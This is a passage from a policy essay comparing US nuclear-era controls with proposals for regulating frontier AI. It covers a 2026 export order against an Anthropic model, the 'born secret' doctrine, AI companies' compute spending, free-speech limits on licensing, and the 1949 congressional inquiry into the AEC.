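A model's weights are the clearest example of technology that export law could control. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who formerly worked on national security at the Justice Department, calls them "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). But ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might have needed to fix the problem.

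The government apparently took the broader view that letting a foreigner use the running model was also an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, raises the same doubt about BIS's authority here as it does for the November rule on rented chips.

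Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend the broader view. A foreign developer can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. Commerce could therefore argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers distil its models.

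The essay responds by pointing to ordinary software, where the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Distillation may well be a more practical danger than this kind of reverse engineering, but that is a better reason to change the rules than to reinterpret them.

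Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an answer explaining how to build a cyberattack tool might itself count as controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. But Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models, not a category of answers, and did not identify which controlled items the answers would help develop. Under this theory, a ban on all foreign use would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

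Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible before the letter was public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written after the letter's text appeared, calls that authority "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgment seems more accurate as applied to ordinary users, though a narrower order covering the weights would have had a stronger legal basis.

No court decided the question. Anthropic complied with the order from the start, but Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its service on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June to overturn it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had employees in Canada who could no longer use the model, and it argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana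 Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Compared with a licensing decision

A nuclear regulator can also act suddenly, as the NRC reasonably did at Peach Bottom without holding a hearing first. The more important differences are in the rules that exist before such an order and in what the company can do afterwards.

| | Commerce's order to Anthropic | An NRC order to shut a licensed reactor |
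|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None for AI models | Safety regulations and the plant's own licence |
| Notice | A call giving 90 minutes, by the company's account | Usually a chance to respond first, unless safety requires immediate action |
| Evidence | None in the letter | The order must state the facts behind it |
| Hearing | None | On request, with the burden of proof on NRC staff |
| Appeal to a court | Very limited | A federal court of appeals |

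The last row reflects a choice by Congress, which exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it weighed the evidence badly. This restriction makes some sense for a shipment of chips to a suspected front company, but it is much harsher for a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people were using.

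On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The four included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Under a licensing statute, Anthropic could have looked up the answers to several of these questions before it released the model.

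### Whether the case shows a need for a statute

Anthropic and several lawyers who examined the order concluded that Congress should legislate. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days before the order. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, but it probably wanted more than to be left alone, since the law it asked for could block its own products.

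Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off for national security, Congress must provide standards and a defined process. Just Security makes a related point: an administration unwilling to adopt general safety rules may have only private, one-off directives to use in an emergency. Other companies then have to guess what would prompt a directive against them. One person familiar with the June order described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now avoid antagonizing the White House.

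Other developers seem to have taken the government's action as a warning. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported that OpenAI had already complained that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

The case for relying on existing powers is that the order worked. Commerce acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, and in less than three weeks it got an improved safeguard and a promise of early access to future models. Congress has spent years on AI bills without passing a comprehensive one. Mayer Brown's lawyers add that BIS could use its present powers in a more orderly way by publishing a technical description of the models that concern it in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know which models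 were covered.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI written while President Biden's reporting order was in force, examines how far such powers might extend. In theory, the President could use the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. The memorandum describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and an unlikely one, since no President has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Its short answer is that existing law could not support full licensing of chips, training and release.

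Others think the existing powers go too far. If access to a model is an export, BIS could require licences for many other online services with foreign users, such as tools that find security flaws in software. An American company might also hesitate to employ foreign researchers if a letter could bar them from its best model overnight. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool" for the purpose. These critics may agree with supporters of a statute, since it could give the government a narrower power with better safeguards. The Congressional Research Service set out several options for Congress in a report of 31 July, according to MeriTalk.

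The best argument for a domestic statute is that the order worked as a domestic recall only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. If it could have, the order would have cut off foreigners and left every American citizen with access. That would have been a reasonable result if the government feared Chinese intelligence. But if it feared that the jailbreak would let people attack banks and hospitals, American criminals would still have been free to use it, and Commerce could not have closed that gap under export law. Anthropic or its competitors may well be able to check nationality before the next order.

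### Nuclear information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Acts restrict dangerous nuclear knowledge, termed Restricted Data, for Americans and foreigners alike. The 1954 Act defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified.

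Officials normally have to decide that information is secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public sources. It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

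In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced the explanation together from public information. The government conceded that much of the material was public but objected to the "exposition of certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction that stopped publication.

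The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed another amateur researcher's letter containing similar information, and the government abandoned the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, including whether it violated the constitutional protection of free speech.

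Even in this case, under its strictest secrecy law, the government had to present evidence to a judge to get an order, whereas Commerce needed only a letter to remove Fable 5. In both cases the other side said that the same information was available elsewhere. Judge Warren rejected that argument, but the government dropped the case once someone else published the information. A regulator that withdraws one AI model faces the same difficulty if several other models can do the same thing.

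Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, researchers at Princeton, think the born-secret rule may apply to AI models. A model that gave a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the instructions together from public sources, as Morland did. The Secretary of Energy or the NRC could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

What counts as secret may depend on how the developer releases a model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and can filter the model's output, perhaps only a particular answer would be secret. If it publishes the weights, anyone may be able to extract the information, and the weights themselves might be "born secret", or classified from the moment they exist. A developer could then break the law by releasing a file that no official had ever classified.

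Zhang and Henderson also think that a developer's own warnings could count against it. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that models were getting closer to posing real nuclear, biological and chemical risks. A court might take such a statement as evidence that the developer had reason to believe its model could reveal something injurious. This would be unfortunate, since it would punish developers that test for the danger and publish what they find.

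The claim that a court would be highly likely to hold a developer liable seems too confident. Judge Warren's 1979 ruling against The Progressive was preliminary and does not bind other courts. A developer that had tested its model and filtered its answers would also have a better defence than the magazine, which knew exactly what it was about to print.

The born-secret rule may also affect state law. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons that their models helped create. Zhang and Henderson warn that federal law may occupy the field of nuclear information and so preempt the nuclear part of such a bill. A state ban on releasing models with nuclear knowledge would probably be vulnerable. State liability rules are less clearly vulnerable, because the Supreme Court allowed damages under state law in *Silkwood*.

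Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, so it could not have justified an order about a cyber jailbreak and would not apply to a model that gives advice on making a pathogen. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions and a clear procedure for evaluating it, particularly for smaller developers without contacts in Washington. They also doubt that secrecy can do much once an ordinary person has a model that can work out what Phillips did. Phillips had drawn a similar conclusion from his own design, and he hoped the design would persuade the government to guard its plutonium better.

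## Private ownership and commercial stakes

The US government owned the nuclear industry before it let private companies in, so it could set their terms of entry. Private companies built the AI industry with investors' money and were selling to a mass market before Congress had passed any comprehensive AI law. A nuclear-style licence for AI would therefore restrict what owners can already do with their property. This is a serious obstacle to licensing every chip, but a much smaller one to a rule for the few largest clusters.

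### The government as owner, landlord and insurer

Private companies worked on the atomic bomb as contractors from the start. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar, and Union Carbide ran enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. The government paid for the plants, owned them and took all the material they produced.

After Congress allowed private ownership of reactors in 1954, the AEC both regulated the owners and leased them fuel. In 1955 it offered to waive the fuel charge for up to seven years for utilities that built demonstration reactors. At Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, the AEC owned the reactor and sold steam to the local utility. OpenJurist's *42 USC 2073*, the current text of the law, still lets the government lease fuel for a fee and also lets it promise to buy back whatever a purchaser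 does not use.

The companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. In March 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers warned that they could not risk their whole business on a few reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, operators had to buy the available insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability for one accident, including deaths and injuries, at $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

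The Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents in 1978, in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. Congress has since shifted most of the cost to the industry. After a serious accident, all reactor operators would now have to contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to about $16 billion.

Nuclear companies accepted licences and inspections as part of a bargain that also gave them fuel, research and insurance. AI developers already have their own chips and researchers, so the government has less to offer them. Its best offer may be federal preemption of state AI laws, which many companies want.

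Nuclear power became a commercial business only after licensing was well established. In December 1963, a New Jersey utility announced a contract for a reactor at Oyster Creek that it expected to compete with coal. According to a history in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD, President Johnson ended an eighteen-year government monopoly of fissile material in August 1964. Enrichment took longer to move to private ownership. Under OpenJurist's text of *42 USC 2061*, the government still owns production plants, except for licensed plants and those of the United States Enrichment Corporation, whose business the government sold to investors in 1998.

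### Who pays for AI compute

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of the increase is for AI.

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October, more than double that of a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), $60.1 billion of this came from "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres. The remaining $47.5 billion came from AI cloud companies and from industrial and other business customers.

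That breakdown doesn't list government purchases separately, so the government's exact share of demand is unclear, but it must be small. GAO puts all federal spending on information technology, including salaries and old systems, at a little over $100 billion a year. The four companies spent twice that in three months. The government therefore has limited influence as a customer. Anthropic, for example, kept growing in 2026 even after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

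Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, the year of Biden's reporting order, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The company took in another $16.96 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which notes that the two companies have counted revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion. Press reports in September had put it near $70 billion, but the third-quarter result fits the lower figure better.

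The developers have also promised to buy large amounts of compute. Anthropic's draft prospectus, described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, listed at least $518 billion in spending over a decade. About 80 per cent of that either could not be cancelled or was owed even if Anthropic did not use the compute. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) later gave a total of nearly $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the company redacted the total in its public filing, and that outside estimates mix firm obligations with spending that may never happen. The firm part of the draft figure, about $414 billion, is the safest guide to what Anthropic would owe if a regulator stopped its work.

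Much of this money circulates among a few companies. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, and both sell it compute. A regulator that refused Anthropic a licence would hurt two of the largest cloud companies as shareholders and suppliers.

### The cost of saying no

Anthropic's firm payments, spread evenly over ten years, would come to about $41 billion a year, or $6.8 billion every 60 days. A 60-day wait would cost that much if every chip sat idle. The real cost would be much lower, because Anthropic could use the spare chips to serve customers, who it says want more compute than it can supply.

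A long refusal would be more serious. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. A ban on training would affect this spending. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, which bring in far more than they cost to run, but it would still be paying for chips ordered for more ambitious work while its rivals caught up.

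Nuclear regulators have also faced owners with billions at stake. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost over $5 billion and never ran commercially, because local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. But the owner was a regulated monopoly, and its customers paid for much of the loss through their electricity bills. An AI developer has competitors, so its investors would bear most of a loss like that.

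Money already spent can also influence the regulator. When unions challenged the construction permit for the Fermi 1 reactor, the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the AEC could let the company build first and prove safety later, at its own financial risk. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public. The AEC later licensed Fermi 1, and part of its fuel melted in 1966. A new AI regulator would face this pressure from the start, because companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars.

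Public shareholders may add to the pressure against slowing AI development. Anthropic's IPO in November raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. An opinion article published by Common Dreams before the IPO argued that once the shares were in ordinary people's pension funds, a "vast investor constituency" would fight any attempt to slow development. It called for Congress to make such sales conditional on a federal licence, with a power to pause training that no compute contract could override, and cited the 1954 Act as a precedent.

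Investors may be less united. The four big spenders lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their third-quarter results, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes this partly to alarm at the cost of AI. Google, Meta and Amazon had spent more cash than they brought in. Some of their shareholders might welcome a rule that slowed every competitor equally, though they would probably oppose one that stopped only their own company.

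The AI industry also funds opposing sides in politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

A regulator would also depend on the companies for technical knowledge. The AEC relied on contractors too, but it owned the laboratories where they worked and could send its own scientists to examine a reactor design. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for the companies that a licensing agency would regulate. Amazon's researchers, not government scientists, found the flaw that led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

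Users are a further constraint on government control. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. Shippingport's customers in Pittsburgh used only the electricity, so the AEC could control the uranium without dealing with them. AI customers use the model itself, and withdrawing it can stop their businesses, as Legion LegalTech found when it lost access to Fable 5.

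### Free speech

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat a licence to train or release an AI model. Mark and Scher, who favour strict controls on dangerous AI, think such a licence could survive a legal challenge if Congress writes it carefully. The largest part of their analysis concerns the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Their main precedent on software concerns an export licence. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, which the government treated as a weapon that needed an export licence. He argued that he was communicating ideas to other researchers, and the courts agreed. But a federal appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only a machine uses, and its decision never became binding precedent.

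Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, are probably protected speech. They think model weights are probably not, since nobody expresses an idea to another person through a trillion numbers. Text that someone produces with a model probably counts as that person's speech, and readers have a right to receive it. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would give the model any rights of its own.

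If releasing a model counts as speech, the licence becomes a "prior restraint", a requirement for permission before speaking. Courts allow some prior restraints, but they expect clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and they expect the government to justify each refusal. Reactor licensing instead puts the burden of proof on the applicant. An AI law that did the same would be legally riskier than one like the FRONTIER Act, where the government has to justify an order to stop.

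Whether safety tests would survive a free speech challenge depends largely on what they measure. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that apply regardless of what speech says, and they have upheld several restrictions on what software does. They are much stricter about rules that single out a subject. A test for whether a model explains how to make a pathogen is based on content, so the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could succeed, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was near. They are less sure that judges would accept a more speculative danger, such as losing control of an AI system, as justification.

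Classifying AI research, on the model of Restricted Data, would be harder to defend than nuclear secrecy was. The government would probably have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It was able to cite Hiroshima when it argued for nuclear secrecy, but AI has caused no comparable disaster.

In their view, computer hardware falls outside the First Amendment. A requirement to register a large cluster, or to report who owns it, should therefore face much less legal trouble than a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model.

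### Delegation, due process and property

Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI would need a new statute, because under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency takes on a matter of great economic and political importance. They also worry that normal rule-making is too slow for AI.

A federal appeals court remarked in 1968 that the 1954 Act was virtually unique in how much discretion it left to the AEC. Congress could probably still delegate that broadly, since the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a statute need only give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. But judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024. If Congress wanted officials to be able to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improved, it would be safer to state that power explicitly in the statute.

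Mark and Scher regard due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property, as a minor problem. They advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They frame this as a Fourteenth Amendment question, but that amendment binds the states. A federal licence would come under the similar clause in the Fifth. A company whose model is already on sale would probably have a stronger claim to a hearing than one applying for the first time.

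If the government seized existing chips, their owners could also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair payment for private property the government takes. When Congress transferred all fissile material to the government, the same section of the law provided compensation for private owners, according to GovInfo, the federal document service. There were hardly any private owners then, so compensating them was cheap, but buying out today's chip owners would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

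Rules on use are much easier to defend. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even for people who had lawfully acquired theirs before the ban, partly because they could still keep them. By that reasoning, Congress could restrict the resale of chips or some uses of them without paying the owners, as long as the owners kept substantial other uses. Reporting requirements can also raise property claims, since trade secrets count as property. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Court held that a company had no claim over secrets it submitted knowing that the agency might disclose them, but could have one where the law had guaranteed confidentiality. Congress would need to set the disclosure terms before companies submitted their first reports.

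### Too general and too diffuse

The most common objection to regulating AI like nuclear technology concerns the technology more than its owners. In AI Frontiers, the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear fission has a few important uses, while AI can be useful in almost any business. They accept that AI might help someone build a weapon, but argue that more physics PhDs might too, and that nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison seems weak, because training a physicist takes years while copying a model takes minutes.

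Horowitz and Kahn have a stronger argument about excludability, meaning whether a government can keep others from getting something. Plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable. They acknowledge that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate the chip supply chain, but they expect Chinese companies to catch up. They add that open models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, which would then have less need for the best chips. If so, export controls would delay the spread of AI but not stop it.

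Klyman and Piliero make a related case in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024). A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can look for those activities as signs of a weapons program. AI has no comparable division between peaceful and harmful use, since a model that helps chemists find a drug may also help a terrorist find a nerve agent. AI development is also spread across many companies, which built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. Once a developer publishes a model, other people can cheaply remove its safeguards.

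The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is not entirely natural. India made its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor it had acquired for peaceful purposes. Governments drew much of the line themselves, through agreements and inspections. They might draw some lines for AI too, for example around models trained mainly on biological data, but a general-purpose model would still have both peaceful and military uses.

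Both pairs of critics support some domestic regulation. Horowitz and Kahn recommend bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration as models. That agency must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, a stricter requirement than anything in the FRONTIER Act. Klyman and Piliero want governments to require risk assessments in secure facilities before developers release advanced systems. They also say that compute "can be controlled", and suggest that countries might notify one another when large training runs begin. They object mainly to the hope of keeping a finished model from spreading.

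Private companies were always involved in the US nuclear programme. DuPont and Union Carbide ran some of its most sensitive plants under strict supervision, so supporters of the nuclear comparison can argue that private expertise is compatible with tight control. But a contractor paid by the government loses little when the government changes the rules, whereas an AI developer may lose its market. The power companies that owned their fuel after 1964 but still needed licences are a closer parallel to AI developers.

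Public ownership did not protect the AEC from commercial pressure, as its handling of Fermi 1 showed. Like the AEC, the Commerce Department, which would run several of the proposed AI schemes, combines promotion with regulation. The nuclear record supports giving regulation to a separate agency, but it does not suggest that the government must own the industry first.

The market for the best chips is concentrated among buyers as well as makers. Hyperscalers accounted for 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. Chinese factories may eventually weaken export controls, as Horowitz and Kahn expect, but they would not make large clusters in Texas harder to find. The critics' argument about excludability is therefore much stronger against export controls than against a domestic register.

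Some developers have asked for binding rules. Sam Altman suggested an equivalent of the NRC for AI, and Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge stop Anthropic's own models. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors, and may not mind rules that are expensive for newcomers. Even so, the developers' requests make it harder to claim that any mandatory rule would ruin the industry. Nuclear companies also asked Congress for a law in 1957, but they wanted it to limit their liability.

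### Every chip or the largest clusters

The number of AI chips alone makes licensing each one impractical. If Nvidia received $40,000 for each chip, including its share of the server and cables, the company's latest quarter of data-centre sales would amount to about 2.7 million chips. By comparison, the NRC supervises about 95 operating power reactors. Nearly all the chips will do ordinary commercial work, so officials would spend most of their time approving licences for harmless uses.

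A reporting duty for clusters above Biden's proposed threshold, about 101,000 H100s, would be far easier to run. At the same assumed price, each cluster would cost about $4 billion, and its owner could easily afford to tell the government where it was. The differences between nuclear technology and AI affect the two kinds of rule unequally:

| Difference from nuclear technology | Licence for every chip | Reporting by the largest clusters |
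|---|---|---|
| Private companies already own the equipment | Millions of existing chips would need approval | A few owners would register and keep their chips |
| Most uses are harmless | Officials would have to judge countless ordinary uses | Owners would report size and location, whatever the use |
| Owners have committed money years ahead | A slow agency could hold up the whole industry | Reporting would delay nobody |
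| Anyone can copy a finished model | The licence could not recall it | The report could not recall it either |

A threshold that high would still miss smugglers, and as algorithms improved, it would also miss smaller developers with dangerous models. Catching smugglers would require reports on smaller purchases too.

A middle option between these two rules is a licence that an agency could refuse, but that only the largest clusters or training runs would need. The small number of applicants would make the system manageable, and the general-purpose objection is weaker when officials examine a few enormous projects instead of millions of chips. The money at stake remains a problem, which Congress could reduce by requiring permission before construction, as it does for reactors, and exempting projects already under way. But if Congress also exempted all the compute that companies have already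 contracted to buy, the licence might not cover much of the frontier for years, since Anthropic's contract with Amazon alone runs to April 2036.

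## Which security hawks supported which controls, in the nuclear era and now

Any domestic rule on compute, even one limited to the largest clusters, would probably need votes from members of Congress who think mainly about China. Supporters of such a rule can cite the hawks of the nuclear era. A general, an AEC commissioner and four members of Congress who shaped nuclear policy between 1945 and 1954 all accepted strict federal controls both at home and on exports. But they wanted domestic controls mainly to protect secrets and weapons, and those controls did little to slow the arms race they cared about. Today's hawks are divided, and several have no clear record on domestic rules.

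### Groves, McMahon and Vandenberg

The War Department's May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have given a part-time commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. The bill assumed that government control was necessary, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, supported it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the bill because it would have kept research under military control in peacetime. They particularly disliked its penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations.

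Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, delayed the bill with a procedural manoeuvre, and President Truman withdrew his support for it. Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement on 20 December.

Groves also opposed McMahon's bill, but because he wanted more control. According to Atomic Archive, he thought its security provisions were weak and gave the military too small a role, and he objected to civilians having custody of the weapons. During the war, he had also secretly organised purchases of uranium ore around the world, partly to keep it from other countries.

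Groves clearly fits the claim that hawks backed both domestic and export controls. Scientists who wanted to work and publish freely resisted his domestic controls. In AI, by contrast, researchers have made some of the strongest calls for domestic rules, and many security hawks are wary of such rules.

In early 1946 McMahon wanted civilian control and fairly free exchange of basic science. *Letter to Senator McMahon* (Truman, 1946) tied the bill to both "our welfare at home" and lasting peace abroad. But that February news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and McMahon's committee rewrote the bill's section on information to emphasise secrecy. McMahon later became a hawk, pressing Truman to build the hydrogen bomb after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

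Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, defended the remaining freedom to share information. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, she argued that America's advantage in weapons could only be temporary, but that the bill could preserve its lead in science. Her argument resembles a common one about AI today, that a country stays ahead more by moving faster than by keeping secrets.

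Vandenberg's main contribution was an amendment that created a Military Liaison Committee to advise the AEC on defence. This gave the armed services a role in the system but not control of it. The Senate approved the bill by voice vote on 1 June, so there is no record of how each senator voted. The House passed it in July by 265 votes to 79.

All three men accepted government ownership of fissile material and a ban on exporting it. They disagreed mostly about whether soldiers or civilians should run the monopoly. No American company owned such material or sold it abroad, so none of them had to choose between security and an existing industry.

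McMahon later had doubts about the export controls. He said he would not have cut off Britain if he had known about its wartime agreement with the United States to share nuclear work.

### The 1949 inquiry

By 1949 several members of Congress thought the AEC was telling the public too much. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the AEC, describes a February meeting at which Senator Tom Connally asked why the agency had to "blah, blah all over the country about these bombs". Senator Millard Tydings said the agency should never have published a photograph of a model of a particle accelerator. Both senators were Democrats, like the President who had appointed the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal.

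Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, went much further. On 22 May he demanded Lilienthal's resignation for "incredible mismanagement". One of his complaints was about exports and another was about material at home, so the inquiry is the best single test of whether a nuclear hawk saw the two as one problem.

The export complaint concerned radioisotopes, radioactive forms of ordinary elements that doctors and researchers use as tracers. The AEC began supplying them to other countries in 1947, and Lewis Strauss was the only one of its five commissioners to vote against doing so. In 1949 it sent a tiny amount of radioactive iron to a military research institute in Norway for work on steel. Radioactive iron cannot sustain a chain reaction, so it could not be made into a nuclear bomb, but Strauss and Hickenlooper feared that such shipments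 could help foreign industry and armed forces.

The domestic complaint was about the AEC's Argonne laboratory, near Chicago. On 7 February staff there found that a bottle holding about 289 grams of uranium was missing from a vault. They thought someone had misplaced it or emptied it into a container with other uranium, and they spent weeks looking. The laboratory's supervisors told Washington on 21 March and a week later asked the FBI to investigate. McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, heard about the loss on 27 April, 79 days after staff discovered it.

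A New York newspaper broke the story on 18 May under the headline "Atom Bomb Uranium Vanishes". That afternoon the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, told the committee that staff had recovered all but just over four grams of the uranium, though not the bottle, and that nobody had stolen anything. McMahon said no harm had been done. Senator William Knowland, a California Republican, said he could not understand how the AEC could be certain where any of its material was. Representative Sterling Cole, a New York Republican, called the delay inexcusable.

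Even the full 289 grams was at most 1.2 per cent of what the IAEA now counts as enough uranium for a first bomb. But Knowland's question was a good one, and the AEC could not answer it in 1965 for the 93.8 kg missing at Apollo. In 1949 senators attacked the AEC for waiting seven weeks to call in the FBI over one bottle, but in 1966 the AEC decided that the far larger Apollo loss needed no FBI investigation.

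The hearings ran from 26 May to 25 August. *Mystery Of Missing Uranium In U.S.A* (Chronicle (Levin), 1949), a New Zealand newspaper report, shows that the attack was broad. Hickenlooper said the AEC had broken the letter and spirit of the security provisions of the Atomic Energy Act, partly by giving people emergency clearances to see secret information. He also objected to a government fellowship for a Communist student in North Carolina and to a plutonium building at Hanford whose estimated cost had more than doubled. Questions about scholarships and isotopes came up in the same sessions as the missing uranium, and according to Time, committee members wanted absolute answers to questions that had none.

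The committee's majority cleared the AEC in an 87-page report, which found that the isotope exports were lawful and that neither the State Department nor the military had objected to them. Hickenlooper's three-page minority report criticized the AEC as slow to develop weapons and lax about security. Time reported that the committee's ten Democrats praised the AEC and six of its Republicans voted against the report. Truman thought the attack was political, since Hickenlooper faced an election in 1950. But Vandenberg, who had once supported Lilienthal, also thought Lilienthal was lax about security, so party loyalty probably doesn't explain all of the criticism.

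Hickenlooper evidently wanted controls both within the United States and on exports. He saw a lost bottle in Illinois and a shipment to Norway as failures by the same agency to guard something valuable to an enemy. But his domestic concern was espionage, and none of the main charges in Hewlett and Duncan's account was about protecting the public from a nuclear accident. The comparable AI measures would be background checks on researchers, protection of model weights and records of who holds the chips, rather than tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

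The dispute over isotope exports, which Strauss and Hickenlooper lost in 1949, resembles the argument over AI chips more closely than most nuclear cases do. Isotopes had many harmless uses, the buyer was an ally, and the two men objected that a useful product might strengthen foreign industry and armies generally.

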